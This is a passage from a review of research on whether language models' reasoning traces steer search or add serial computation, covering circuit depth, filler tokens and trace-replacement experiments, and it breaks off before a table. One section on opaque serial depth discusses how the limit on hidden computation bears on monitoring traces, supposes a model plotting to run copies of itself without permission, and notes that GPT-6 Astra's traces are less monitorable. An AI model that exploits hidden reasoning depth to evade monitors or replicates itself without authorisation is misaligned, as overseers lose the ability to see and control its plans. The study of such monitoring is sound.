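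Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe the difference in terms of circuits. A written trace works through a circuit gate by gate, so the number of tokens grows with the circuit's size, while a looped model works through it level by level, so the number of loops grows with its depth. They trained both kinds of model on a task of the same type as the swaps, with 64 moves to combine. The looped model scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six, the number of rounds it takes to merge 64 items in pairs. The model with a trace scored 0.8% with 16 written steps and 100% with 32. Loops had less of an advantage on edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another, where eight loops gave 90.7% and 64 written steps gave 94.8%. These counts don't compare total processing, because a loop recomputes every position while a written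 step computes only one.

Written traces have an advantage over looped models on problems where randomness helps. Some counting problems are too hard to solve exactly, but repeated random trials give a good estimate. A model that samples its trace can run these trials in the text. The looped models that Xu and Sato analyse can't, because they make no random choices between one output token and the next. Xu and Sato's proof assumes that some of these problems have an efficient random method but no efficient deterministic one.

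### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure that applies to particular models. They called it *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an intermediate result that a person could read. They treat the whole process of answering, including every pass and every sampled token, as one large circuit. They then mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens, and measure the longest path between them.

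The gates in this circuit handle numbers instead of bits. Each gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. Adding n numbers takes log₂(n) levels, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pair totals, and so on.

A small network shows how the count works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, for a depth of 2.
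- The second hidden layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9.

The limit for Gemma 3 27B is calculated the same way. In 52 of its 62 layers, attention covers only a window of recent text, and each of these layers contributes 185. The other ten attend to the whole text and contribute 165 + 2 × log₂(T) each, where T is the number of tokens. The log term is doubled because attention sums over the whole text twice. Looking up the input token and choosing the output add another 52. The total is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T), or 11,662 at the model's full context length of about 128,000 tokens.

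A trace of 1,000 tokens raises the upper limit on total serial depth from about 11,700 to about 11.7 million. The opaque serial depth stays at 11,662 because every sampled token is a readable point, so all the extra steps depend on what passes through the text. These figures are upper limits because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest is generally infeasible.

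Much depends on which tokens count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and the developer has neither added a new kind of output nor retrained the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary RL doesn't change a token's status, even if the trace becomes garbled.

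The Redwood method also allows more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit values. This lowers the limit for Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, to 1,954, from 4,490 in the Google DeepMind count. Depths are therefore comparable only within one method. By the Redwood method, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and at historical rates of growth the depth of standard transformers would double only every three or four years.

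A change of architecture could raise opaque depth much faster. Running the whole stack of layers twice for each token doubles it. Coconut, which feeds vectors instead of tokens back into the model, would multiply it by 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The measure also has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because of a long series of calculations that rescale just 16 numbers at a time, which Sheffield and colleagues think could not support any dangerous hidden reasoning.

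The limit on a model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes. Between passes it hands on the current tokens and, at each position, a vector that blends likely tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at 608,016 if those vectors count as unreadable. That is 28.6 times the limit of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which DiffusionGemma derives. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, which would reduce its limit to about a third.

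Engels and colleagues then restricted each vector to its eight most likely tokens, and the model did just as well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. When they instead kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at what the final text would say at or near that position. If this evidence is enough to count the states between passes as readable, the limit falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

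These limits matter for monitoring AI systems. If a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than a single pass allows, some of the reasoning has to go through the trace, where a person or another model can look for it. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model plotting to run copies of itself without permission, which they expect to take a good deal of developing and revising. The protection is partial because some harmful acts need little planning, and a step that passes through text may still be hard to understand. The traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models, although the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is less than twice that of GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

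### From what is possible to what models do

The theorems show that a long trace can provide computation that a single pass probably can't. It is much less certain that real models produce long traces for this reason.

A fixed number of layers can be enough for inputs of realistic length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for tasks like tracking swapped objects on inputs of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. At that rate, every four extra layers double the length. If each swap were one token, a model with Gemma's 62 layers could in principle track five objects through about 19,000 swaps without writing anything. A model that writes out 100 swaps may therefore be doing in text what it could do in one pass with different weights.

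Training may or may not find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models of different depths on hard tasks of this kind, and the depth the models needed closely matched the theory. But those models were trained on one task at a time. A language model learns mostly from text written by people, who work through such a list one step at a time, so it may never learn to merge the swaps in pairs. If it doesn't, its trace makes up for the missing method, even though the model has enough layers to use that method.

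The same gap between possible and actual weights affects the claims made for traces. The proofs show that some transformer can use every written token as an exact step in a calculation, but a trained model makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete 1,000 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Long serial calculations in text are much less useful without checking, and the theorems don't cover how well a trained model checks its work.

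The lower bounds on depth apply to families of problems that grow without limit, and usually to the hardest cases in each family, so they don't apply to a single problem from the competition benchmarks that reasoning models are known for. A circuit with the right answer built in can solve any one problem with almost no depth, so no theorem can show that the problem needs a certain number of steps. Researchers could try to prove a bound for a whole family, such as all the problems that might appear in one kind of contest, but nobody has defined such a family precisely enough to prove anything about it.

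The way people solve a problem is also an unreliable guide to whether a model needs a trace. Long multiplication takes a person many steps, but it lies in TC0. Without a trace, GPT-6 Astra can already do about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. For most benchmark questions, the only way to find out whether a model needs the steps in its trace is to remove or replace them and see whether it still gets the answer.

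## The case that search and serial computation cannot be separated

Tracking swapped objects takes many steps but no choices, while choosing to write a careful solution instead of a quick reply takes hardly any steps. Most problems that people give reasoning models require both, because the model tries something and uses the result to decide what to try next. People who hold the third view think it makes little sense to ask whether such a trace steers or computes, since it does both in the same steps.

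Sloan classes search as steering, and uses the phrase "thinking as search" for the times when people think harder by thinking in the right direction. On the third view, search belongs equally under computation, because it is also a long computation.

### Reasoning as search

The clearest definition comes from a guide to evaluating language models. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search through intermediate states:

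s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, and each s is a state, such as a partly simplified equation. The solver picks each operation f based on the state before it, and stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal. A recipe with 50 fixed steps is not a search, because neither its steps nor its stopping point depends on what the solver has found so far.

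This is why Nwadike and colleagues think a fixed number of steps can't support search. If a model always gets five steps, it will miss a solution that takes six, unless it can fit more into each step. Allowing more steps only raises the limit. A single forward pass, with its fixed number of layers, is the extreme case. A model that writes a trace can keep going until a candidate solution passes the test or the trace reaches its length limit.

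Accepting this definition means accepting that reasoning consists of dependent steps, so the definition can't settle the dispute by itself. Complexity theory provides some independent support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that low-depth circuits probably can't solve the problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to mathematics and physical simulation. It compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. The total work may be the same, but only the easy puzzles can be split among many solvers working at once, because each blank in the hard one depends on the others.

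Some searches don't need many steps in sequence. For example, ten thousand people could each try a different four-digit lock code at the same time. Solving a maze also takes fewer sequential steps than it seems to if the whole map is in the prompt. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes how a transformer can store, for each place on the map, the set of places reachable from it, and merge these sets so that they can double in size at every layer. The view that search and serial computation cannot be separated is most convincing when the solver has to work out one state before it can see the options that follow, as in a proof where each move depends on the expression produced by the last.

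### One token, two jobs

In depth-first search, the solver moves to a place it hasn't visited and turns back when it reaches a dead end. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how a two-layer transformer can do this by writing one token per move. One attention head favours places directly reachable from the current place and cancels those already in the trace. Another gives a lower score to the place the search came from, so the model turns back only when it can't go forward.

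Every token in this trace records progress and affects the next choice. Without a record of the places it has visited, the model could keep entering the same dead end.

Extra layers help a transformer choose its moves in a search. With k layers, where k is at least three, it can check before each move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps, which is nine steps for six layers, 17 for seven and 33 for eight. More serial computation within each forward pass therefore gives better direction to the search in the trace. The construction for these deeper models lets each token attend to later text as well as earlier text, which ordinary language models can't do, and Ma and Sojoudi warn that checking further ahead doesn't by itself guarantee a faster search in the worst case.

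### A search algorithm that nobody taught

These constructions show what a transformer could do. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) looked for a search algorithm in models trained only on questions and answers.

Each problem lists statements of the form "A is B", which form a network of one-way links. The question names a starting term and two candidates, and asks which candidate the links lead to. Cheng and Zhang trained small four-layer models on problems where the answer was three to six links, or hops, away, then tested them on problems with seven to twelve hops.

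The study compared five versions of the same model. One answered at once, one wrote out a proof first, and one had six identical pause tokens. The other two reasoned in *latent* steps, feeding back six vectors instead of tokens, as Coconut does. In one of these, the bottleneck model, the answer could draw only on the six vectors, not on the original question.

The *frontier* at depth d is the set of terms reachable from the start by a path of exactly d links. To advance it, a solver finds every statement whose first term is in the frontier and collects the second terms. In the bottleneck model, an attention head in the last layer does most of this lookup, using keys that identify the first terms and values that supply the second. A small network in the same layer then helps incorporate the result into the vector for the next iteration.

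Cheng and Zhang first checked whether problems with similar frontiers also produced similar vectors. In the bottleneck model, deeper frontiers matched later iterations. This model also had the highest diagonality, a score that is zero if the best match stays at one iteration and one if it moves steadily later as the frontier gets deeper.

A match like this is weak evidence. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) had found similar signs of search in a model with no recurrence on an earlier version of the task. Removing Coconut's latent steps lowered its accuracy on that task only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%.

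Cheng and Zhang therefore also intervened. They built pairs of networks that differed only in two swapped links at a chosen depth, which reversed the right answer. Partway through one problem, they replaced the model's vector with the one from the paired problem and let the model finish. This could flip the answer from an early iteration when the swapped links were near the start, but only from later iterations when they were deeper, as we would expect if the frontier moves outwards. Eight of the model's 20 components were enough to reproduce its choices in about 91% of problems with seven to twelve hops. Without those eight, agreement fell to 53%, close to chance.

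The two latent models were the most accurate on the longer problems, with the bottleneck model slightly ahead. The bottleneck model still used six vectors for up to twelve hops, so some iterations must have covered more than one hop. It did about as well with five or seven vectors. This qualifies the claim about fixed budgets, because six steps were enough for a search twice as deep as the training problems, though no fixed number can be enough for every depth.

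The model that wrote proofs did worst on the longer problems. It tended to choose its first step by a superficial cue, the number of links into and out of the next term. It had learned from the shortest proofs, which contain no dead ends, so it had no examples of recovering from a bad choice. Its trace had plenty of serial steps, but they were poorly directed. The study is good evidence that a recurrent model can discover search, but the models were tiny, the task was artificial, and the search took place in vectors rather than words.

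In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) found similar signs in a larger pretrained model, a looped one with 3.5 billion parameters. They read off its preferred answer to multiple-choice questions after every loop. Its preferences took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously wrong. In 32% of cases it settled on one answer for a while and then switched to another. But a process that just accumulates evidence would also take longer when the options are close, so this is weaker evidence of search than the transplanted vectors.

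### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a solver must make 20 two-way choices in sequence to reach a solution. It sees each choice only after making the previous one, and it learns whether it was right only at the end. If it fails, it starts again.

| Chance of choosing correctly | Success per run | Average runs needed | Average total steps | Steps in sequence in the successful run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
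| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 20 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 | 165 | 20 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 24 | 20 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20 | 20 |

When a problem takes 20 correct choices in a row, raising the accuracy of each choice from 50% to 90% cuts the expected number of attempts by a factor of more than 100,000. That is a strong argument for steering, but every successful attempt still takes 20 dependent steps.

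The benefit of good direction also depends on how soon the solver detects a mistake. If it could detect each wrong turn immediately and take the other branch, guessing would need only 30 steps on average and choosing with 90% accuracy would need 22, so better direction would save about a quarter of the work. But detecting mistakes early usually takes computation, so more checking and better direction can substitute for each other.

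Look-ahead works the same way. Suppose the prompt contained the whole tree, with its two million or so branches, and a transformer chose branches at random, with equal probability, until the goal was within its look-ahead range. With Ma and Sojoudi's six layers, it would have to guess the first 11 choices, and one run in 2,048 would succeed. With seven layers, it would have to guess three, and one run in eight would succeed. With eight layers, the goal would be in range from the start, so adding two layers would have the same effect as perfect steering.

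A solver could avoid taking the 20 steps in sequence by guessing whole paths and checking them in parallel, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the path. Twenty choices give about a million paths, and 40 give more than a trillion. They also acknowledge that when a problem is so hard that the search itself takes exponential time, the total amount of work matters more than the number of sequential steps. The first row of the table is an example. The difficulty is its 21 million steps, and a longer chain within each run wouldn't help.

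Extra length is also of little use to a solver that searches carelessly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, consider a solver that can backtrack as often as it likes but sometimes overlooks a branch. If it avoids this with probability q at each choice, and m of the endpoints of a tree of depth d are solutions, its chance of finding one is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

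With a depth of 20, one solution and q = 0.9, the chance of success is 13.5%, even with a practically unlimited number of steps. With ten solutions it rises to 77%, so a careless searcher can look competent on a test whose problems have many solutions.

### When the question still has an answer

A successful run in this example needs both direction and the 20 steps, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the success came from each. We can still ask which of the two a solver has too little of.

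One way to separate search from serial computation is to fix the number of tokens and vary direction. Given 160 steps, enough for eight runs of 20, the solver that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds about 65% of the time, while the one that chooses correctly half the time succeeds about once per 131,000 sets of eight runs. Both do the same amount of computation at the same serial depth, so the whole difference comes from direction. The other way is to fix direction and vary usable depth. A solver that always chooses correctly but has to stop after 19 steps will never finish a 20-step problem, however many runs it gets.

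*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of small model on the number game Countdown, giving both equal computation. The models that wrote out a search, including dead ends, did worse than those that sampled separate direct solutions, partly because they had learned an inefficient search order from their training examples. Direction mattered more than a longer chain of steps on Countdown, but on hard Sudoku puzzles the models that wrote out a search did better.

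*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) came closer to fixing the direction in which the model works. Its networks have several equally long paths leading out from a centre, and the model must name the first place on a path when given the last. Only one route leads back from the end, so a model working backwards has no choices to make. Without a trace, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could learn this task for at most five steps. GPT-5.4 managed seven with examples in the prompt but no training on the task. When models could write out the backward path, they learned to handle 20 steps after 20 training updates.

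When the models without a trace failed on paths longer than those in their training, they mostly named a place further along the correct path. They had found the right branch but hadn't followed it all the way back. The comparison between models with and without a trace is still confounded, because the written examples also taught the method. In earlier work, small models managed at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mix of easy and hard cases, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of discovering the method without help.

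The third view is therefore right that one trace can both steer search and add computation, but wrong if it means that no experiment can tell the two apart. The three views suggest different answers to four testable questions.

| Question | Traces steer | Traces add computation | The two are inseparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do content-free tokens help? | No, because they give no direction | Only where extra parallel work is enough | Not with a long search, because they keep no record of it |
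| Can a base model succeed if it gets many attempts? | Yes, on nearly everything the reasoning model solves | Not if the problem needs a longer chain than it writes | Yes with few choices, but the cost soars as choices multiply |
| Can a few changed tokens alter the outcome? | Yes, wherever they change the approach | Mainly if they change a result that later steps use | Yes, if the model has enough steps left to follow the new path |
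| Does one long trace beat many short ones? | Not if some of the short ones start in the right direction | Yes, when each step needs the one before | Yes, when later choices depend on earlier results |

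## Whether the words in a trace matter, or only their number

If a reasoning trace helped only by giving the model more tokens to process, any text of the same length would help as much. Researchers have tested this with random tokens, reasoning about the wrong question, rows of dots, and longer and shorter versions of the same argument.

### Replacing the trace with other text

The cleanest comparison comes from Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They gave five open models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from a range of fields). Each model wrote a full trace for each question. The researchers then cut the trace at every tenth of its length, put the part before each cut back into the prompt, and made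 the model choose a letter immediately.

The models answered 31% to 42% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without any trace and 49% to 73% with the full trace. Accuracy mostly rose with each extra tenth of the trace, and fastest over the last 40%.

The researchers then replaced the trace with three other texts, each with as many tokens as the trace. The ranges below cover all five models and both tests.

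| Text in the place of the trace | What it has in common with the real trace | Change from having no trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real trace | Everything | +18 to +33 points |
| Random tokens | Length | −4 to +4 points |
| The trace for a different question | Length and style | −18 to +3 points |
| The real trace with its tokens shuffled | Length and vocabulary | 0 to +11 points |

The random tokens didn't help, so a longer prompt isn't enough by itself. The trace for a different question often made the models worse, so the style of careful reasoning isn't enough either. This is a problem for the version of the steering view in which a trace works mainly by establishing that the document is a careful worked solution, because a trace for a different question should establish that too. The shuffled tokens kept some of the benefit, so the vocabulary of a trace carries some information about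 the answer, but most of the gain depends on the order of the tokens.

Random tokens are a poor test of extra computation, though. Nobody trains models to compute anything useful while processing random tokens, and these tokens may disrupt the computation the models would otherwise do. The result shows that these models don't benefit from random tokens, but it doesn't rule out that some model could benefit from extra tokens without content.

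The design also cannot rule out the serial version of the computation view. Even a model's own trace adds almost no serial depth when pasted back into the prompt. The model did the serial work earlier, while writing the trace, and the text contains the results. When answering, it does the same amount of processing with each of the four texts. Someone who holds the serial view would therefore also expect the real trace to outperform the others, because only the real trace contains those results in usable form.

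### When a longer trace follows the same plan

Ballon and colleagues also found that shorter traces tended to be more accurate. A model may write more on questions that are hard for it, so this doesn't show that length itself reduces accuracy.

Wang and Reid (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026) tried to remove this effect. They sampled many answers to the same question from each of 25 models, then paired a shorter trace with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The model generated both traces without intervention, unlike in experiments that force it to continue by adding the word "Wait".

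In the raw samples from Qwen3-4B, trace length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, which fell to about zero when the plan was held constant. On MATH-500, how much the longer trace changed accuracy depended on which model judged the plans.

| Models | Qwen3 model as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +1.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
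| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 points | −2.4 points |

Some models without reasoning training gained more on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics word problems, where Mistral 7B gained 7.9 points. The distilled models' gain seems to be specific to DeepSeek's released weights, because models that other groups trained by a similar recipe didn't show it.

Wang and Reid had a model label the function of the extra tokens in the longer trace, without telling it which trace had reached the right answer. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when it was right, both in the distilled models and in other reasoning models. A check adds computation, but its result can also steer the search by sending the model back to an earlier step, so this finding doesn't favour either view.

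In a second experiment, Wang and Reid gave the models short and long rewrites of the same reasoning. The models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the long version. This advantage was larger when every number in the rewrites was replaced with a placeholder, but filler of the same length gave no advantage.

These comparisons measure the effect of surplus text. Both traces in a pair contain enough steps to carry out the plan, so comparing them can't show whether the model needed those steps. The longer trace must also follow the same plan as the shorter one, which excludes most of the text a model writes while searching for a plan.

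### Dots, counting and other filler

*Filler tokens* are placed between the question and the answer and contain no information about the problem. They test the effect of added computation better than random tokens do, because a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300 is familiar and predictable.

In tests from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether this was a limit of transformers or only of what those models had learned. They trained small four-layer models on 3SUM. In this problem, the model receives a list of entries, each made of a few digits, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum.

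With 12 entries in the list, the models got 100% with dots and 66% without, which was close to guessing. A model can use each dot to add one pair of entries and look for a third that completes the sum, so the problem needs many parallel computations rather than a long sequence of them. The researchers also retrained only the last attention layer of a finished model while giving it fewer dots. Its accuracy rose as the number of dots increased, reaching 98% at about 60% of the original count, so the model was doing useful computation at the dots' positions.

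Learning to use the dots was difficult. The models succeeded when half of their training examples wrote out the pair sums in a fixed order, which in effect demonstrated the parallel method. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on a longer version of the problem, no better than without dots. When each step in the demonstrations depended on the previous one, the models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. Most written reasoning has steps that depend on each other in this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they left open that larger ones might.

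Larger models benefit from filler text. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, credit Greenblatt with showing that recent models do so without special training. Counting to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions, to 34%. In December 2025, the same kind of filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 mostly easy competition problems that it had to answer without a reasoning trace. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem all worked about as well as counting. Changing how the prompt explained the filler's purpose made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint that it should try harder.

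With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same problems. Filler raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the 46-point gain from written reasoning. The filler was much shorter than the longest traces, so this comparison doesn't control for length. But more filler probably wouldn't close the gap, because the gains level off and very long filler often lowers accuracy.

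Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
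| System of equations | Find 3y − 79 if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots contain no hint about how to solve the equations, yet they nearly doubled both models' accuracy. A gain this large rules out the strict steering prediction that tokens without content should have no effect.

On the task with one fact, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters as filler than with the same filler in order. This supports the suspicion that the random tokens in the multiple-choice experiment were an unfair substitute for extra computation. The benefit of filler also depends on the model. A large Qwen3 model gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition, and three of the five models that Ballon and colleagues tested were smaller models from the same family.

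Most of these experiments supplied the filler in the prompt, but models can also produce it themselves. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when the researchers told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

### What the model does at the filler positions

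A gain from filler doesn't by itself show that the model works on the problem at the filler positions, so Brauer and colleagues ran a transplant test. They paired questions that required adding the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. As the model processed one question, they replaced the keys and values stored at the filler positions with those from the other.

After the transplant, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the same test on equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases. More often, the transplant just made the answer wrong. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what is stored at the filler positions and partly on other parts of the text.

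The researchers then examined what was stored there using the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact was readable at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two facts were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

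The system of equations gives the clearest comparison between filler and a written trace. In the table's example, the model has to go from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and finally 164.

- When the model answers immediately, these values appear one after another up the layers at the position of the answer.
- With 25 dots, the values still appear in the same order up the layers, but spread across the dots.
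- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

With filler, the model seems to spread its ordinary single-pass computation over more positions, while with a written trace it saves each result as text. Brauer and colleagues caution that the evidence is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms. The comparison does agree with the theory that filler dots allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

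Extra positions can help this much with equations that have to be solved in order because the chain has only four steps. Both models have about 60 layers, so a single pass is deep enough to solve it. The extra positions probably make the model more reliable at something it could already do some of the time. Dots wouldn't be enough for a chain with hundreds of dependent steps.

Filler didn't help on these tasks when it came before the question, as we would expect if the model uses it to work on the question. But this can't fully explain the gains from filler, because *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some remain even when the filler tokens can't attend to the question.

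### Models trained on the wrong traces

The strongest evidence that a trace's content is unimportant comes from experiments with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program could check every step of these traces, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary prose.

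For one group of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the problems, so each training example had a maze, the trace from an unrelated maze, and the correct path through the first maze. The table shows how often models found a valid path in new mazes of the type they were trained on.

| Training examples | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes with loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 10% | – |
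| Correct trace and path | 80% | 56% |
| Another maze's trace and path | 83% | 89% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, although none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving. Reinforcement learning then raised the model with irrelevant traces to 99.5% on the first type of maze, compared with 89.6% for the model with correct traces. A second run of the experiment on cave-like mazes, from a different random starting point, gave similar results: 87% for irrelevant traces and 65% for correct ones.

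This result is compatible with the multiple-choice experiment, in which another question's trace was useless or harmful, because the two experiments measure different things. Ballon and colleagues took trained models that relied on their traces and replaced the text just before the models answered, which shows what those models use. Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the text before training, so training could adjust the weights until the model found the path without relying on the trace's content. Their experiment therefore shows what a model can learn to do without. A model that has learned to rely on the numbers in its trace will fail when someone changes them, even if different training could have taught it not to need them.

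Irrelevant traces may help in at least two ways. The model may learn to treat the trace as filler and use its positions to work out the path in parallel. Or predicting thousands of steps from other mazes may teach it something general about mazes that it can't learn from paths alone. The first explanation would support the idea that extra computation helps regardless of what the words mean. If the second is right, the benefit would come from training, and the trace might contribute little when the model answers. The comparison with path-only training can't distinguish the two, because path-only training removes both the extra positions and the extra training text.

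The effect also seems weaker in a model already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops and tested it on several types of maze.

| Training examples | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Mazes made by a random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct trace and path | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
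| Another maze's trace and path | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these preliminary results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on irrelevant traces did far better than the original model, which solved only 1.3% of the first type. But training on paths alone is the more relevant comparison, and irrelevant traces gave no advantage over it on any of these three types, while correct traces added 21 points on mazes with long corridors. So the maze results show that a model can do well with a meaningless trace, but they are weak evidence that current reasoning models work this way.

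The same kind of model can also show whether the length of a trace reflects how much computation a problem needs. The number of steps A* takes to solve a maze exactly measures the maze's difficulty for that algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues found that on mazes like those in training, ranking the mazes by difficulty and by trace length gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On cave-like mazes, which the model hadn't seen in training, the correlation was 0.02.

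In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested a model on the easiest possible problems, 100 grids with no walls. The model solved five. On some, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid path. They conclude that a trace's length depends more on how far a problem is from the training data than on how hard it is.

These small models learned only to imitate one algorithm, so their failure on an empty grid provides little evidence about how a large reasoning model allocates its tokens. It does show that a long trace doesn't necessarily contain much useful computation, since a model may write at length because it isn't making progress toward a solution.

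### Direction or stored results

For most models and tasks tested so far, a few points of the gain can come from extra tokens alone, and much more comes from their content. That content can help either by steering the search or by storing an intermediate result. Random tokens and traces for other questions provide neither kind of help, so their failure can't show which kind the model was missing.

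Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, came closer to an answer by removing different parts of finished traces. They made three models answer immediately after reading altered versions of their own traces. On problems from AIME 2025, putting the lines of the trace in random order changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, while shuffling all the tokens cut it from 78–91% to 1–16%. This helps interpret the multiple-choice experiment, whose shuffled traces were also scrambled down to fragments of words. The models relied on intact words and numbers, but on mathematics problems the order of the lines made almost no difference.

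Chen and colleagues also hid particular kinds of content. Hiding all letters, including those in phrases like "but wait" and "let's try", raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 4.7 points, while hiding the digits reduced accuracy to zero. At first sight this is strong evidence that the trace stores results, since the model needed the numbers but not the words that give direction.

A full trace usually already contains the answer, so hiding the digits hides the answer too, and a model that has to reply immediately on a hard AIME problem has no chance to work it out again. The models weren't simply choosing the number that appeared most often, because inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one didn't change their accuracy. But the experiment still tests how a model extracts an answer from a finished trace, and it gives much less evidence about how the model reached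 that answer. The words "But wait" may be useless for extracting the final answer even if they were essential for avoiding a mistake while the model was writing the trace. Similarly, the model may have needed the earlier lines to write each new one, even though it can read the finished lines in any order.

Even for reading, the result isn't general. On competitive programming problems, shuffling the lines cost the three models between 2 and 10 points.

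Unfinished traces avoid some of this difficulty because they are less likely to state the answer. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. The table shows how often the second model answered the GPQA Diamond questions correctly.

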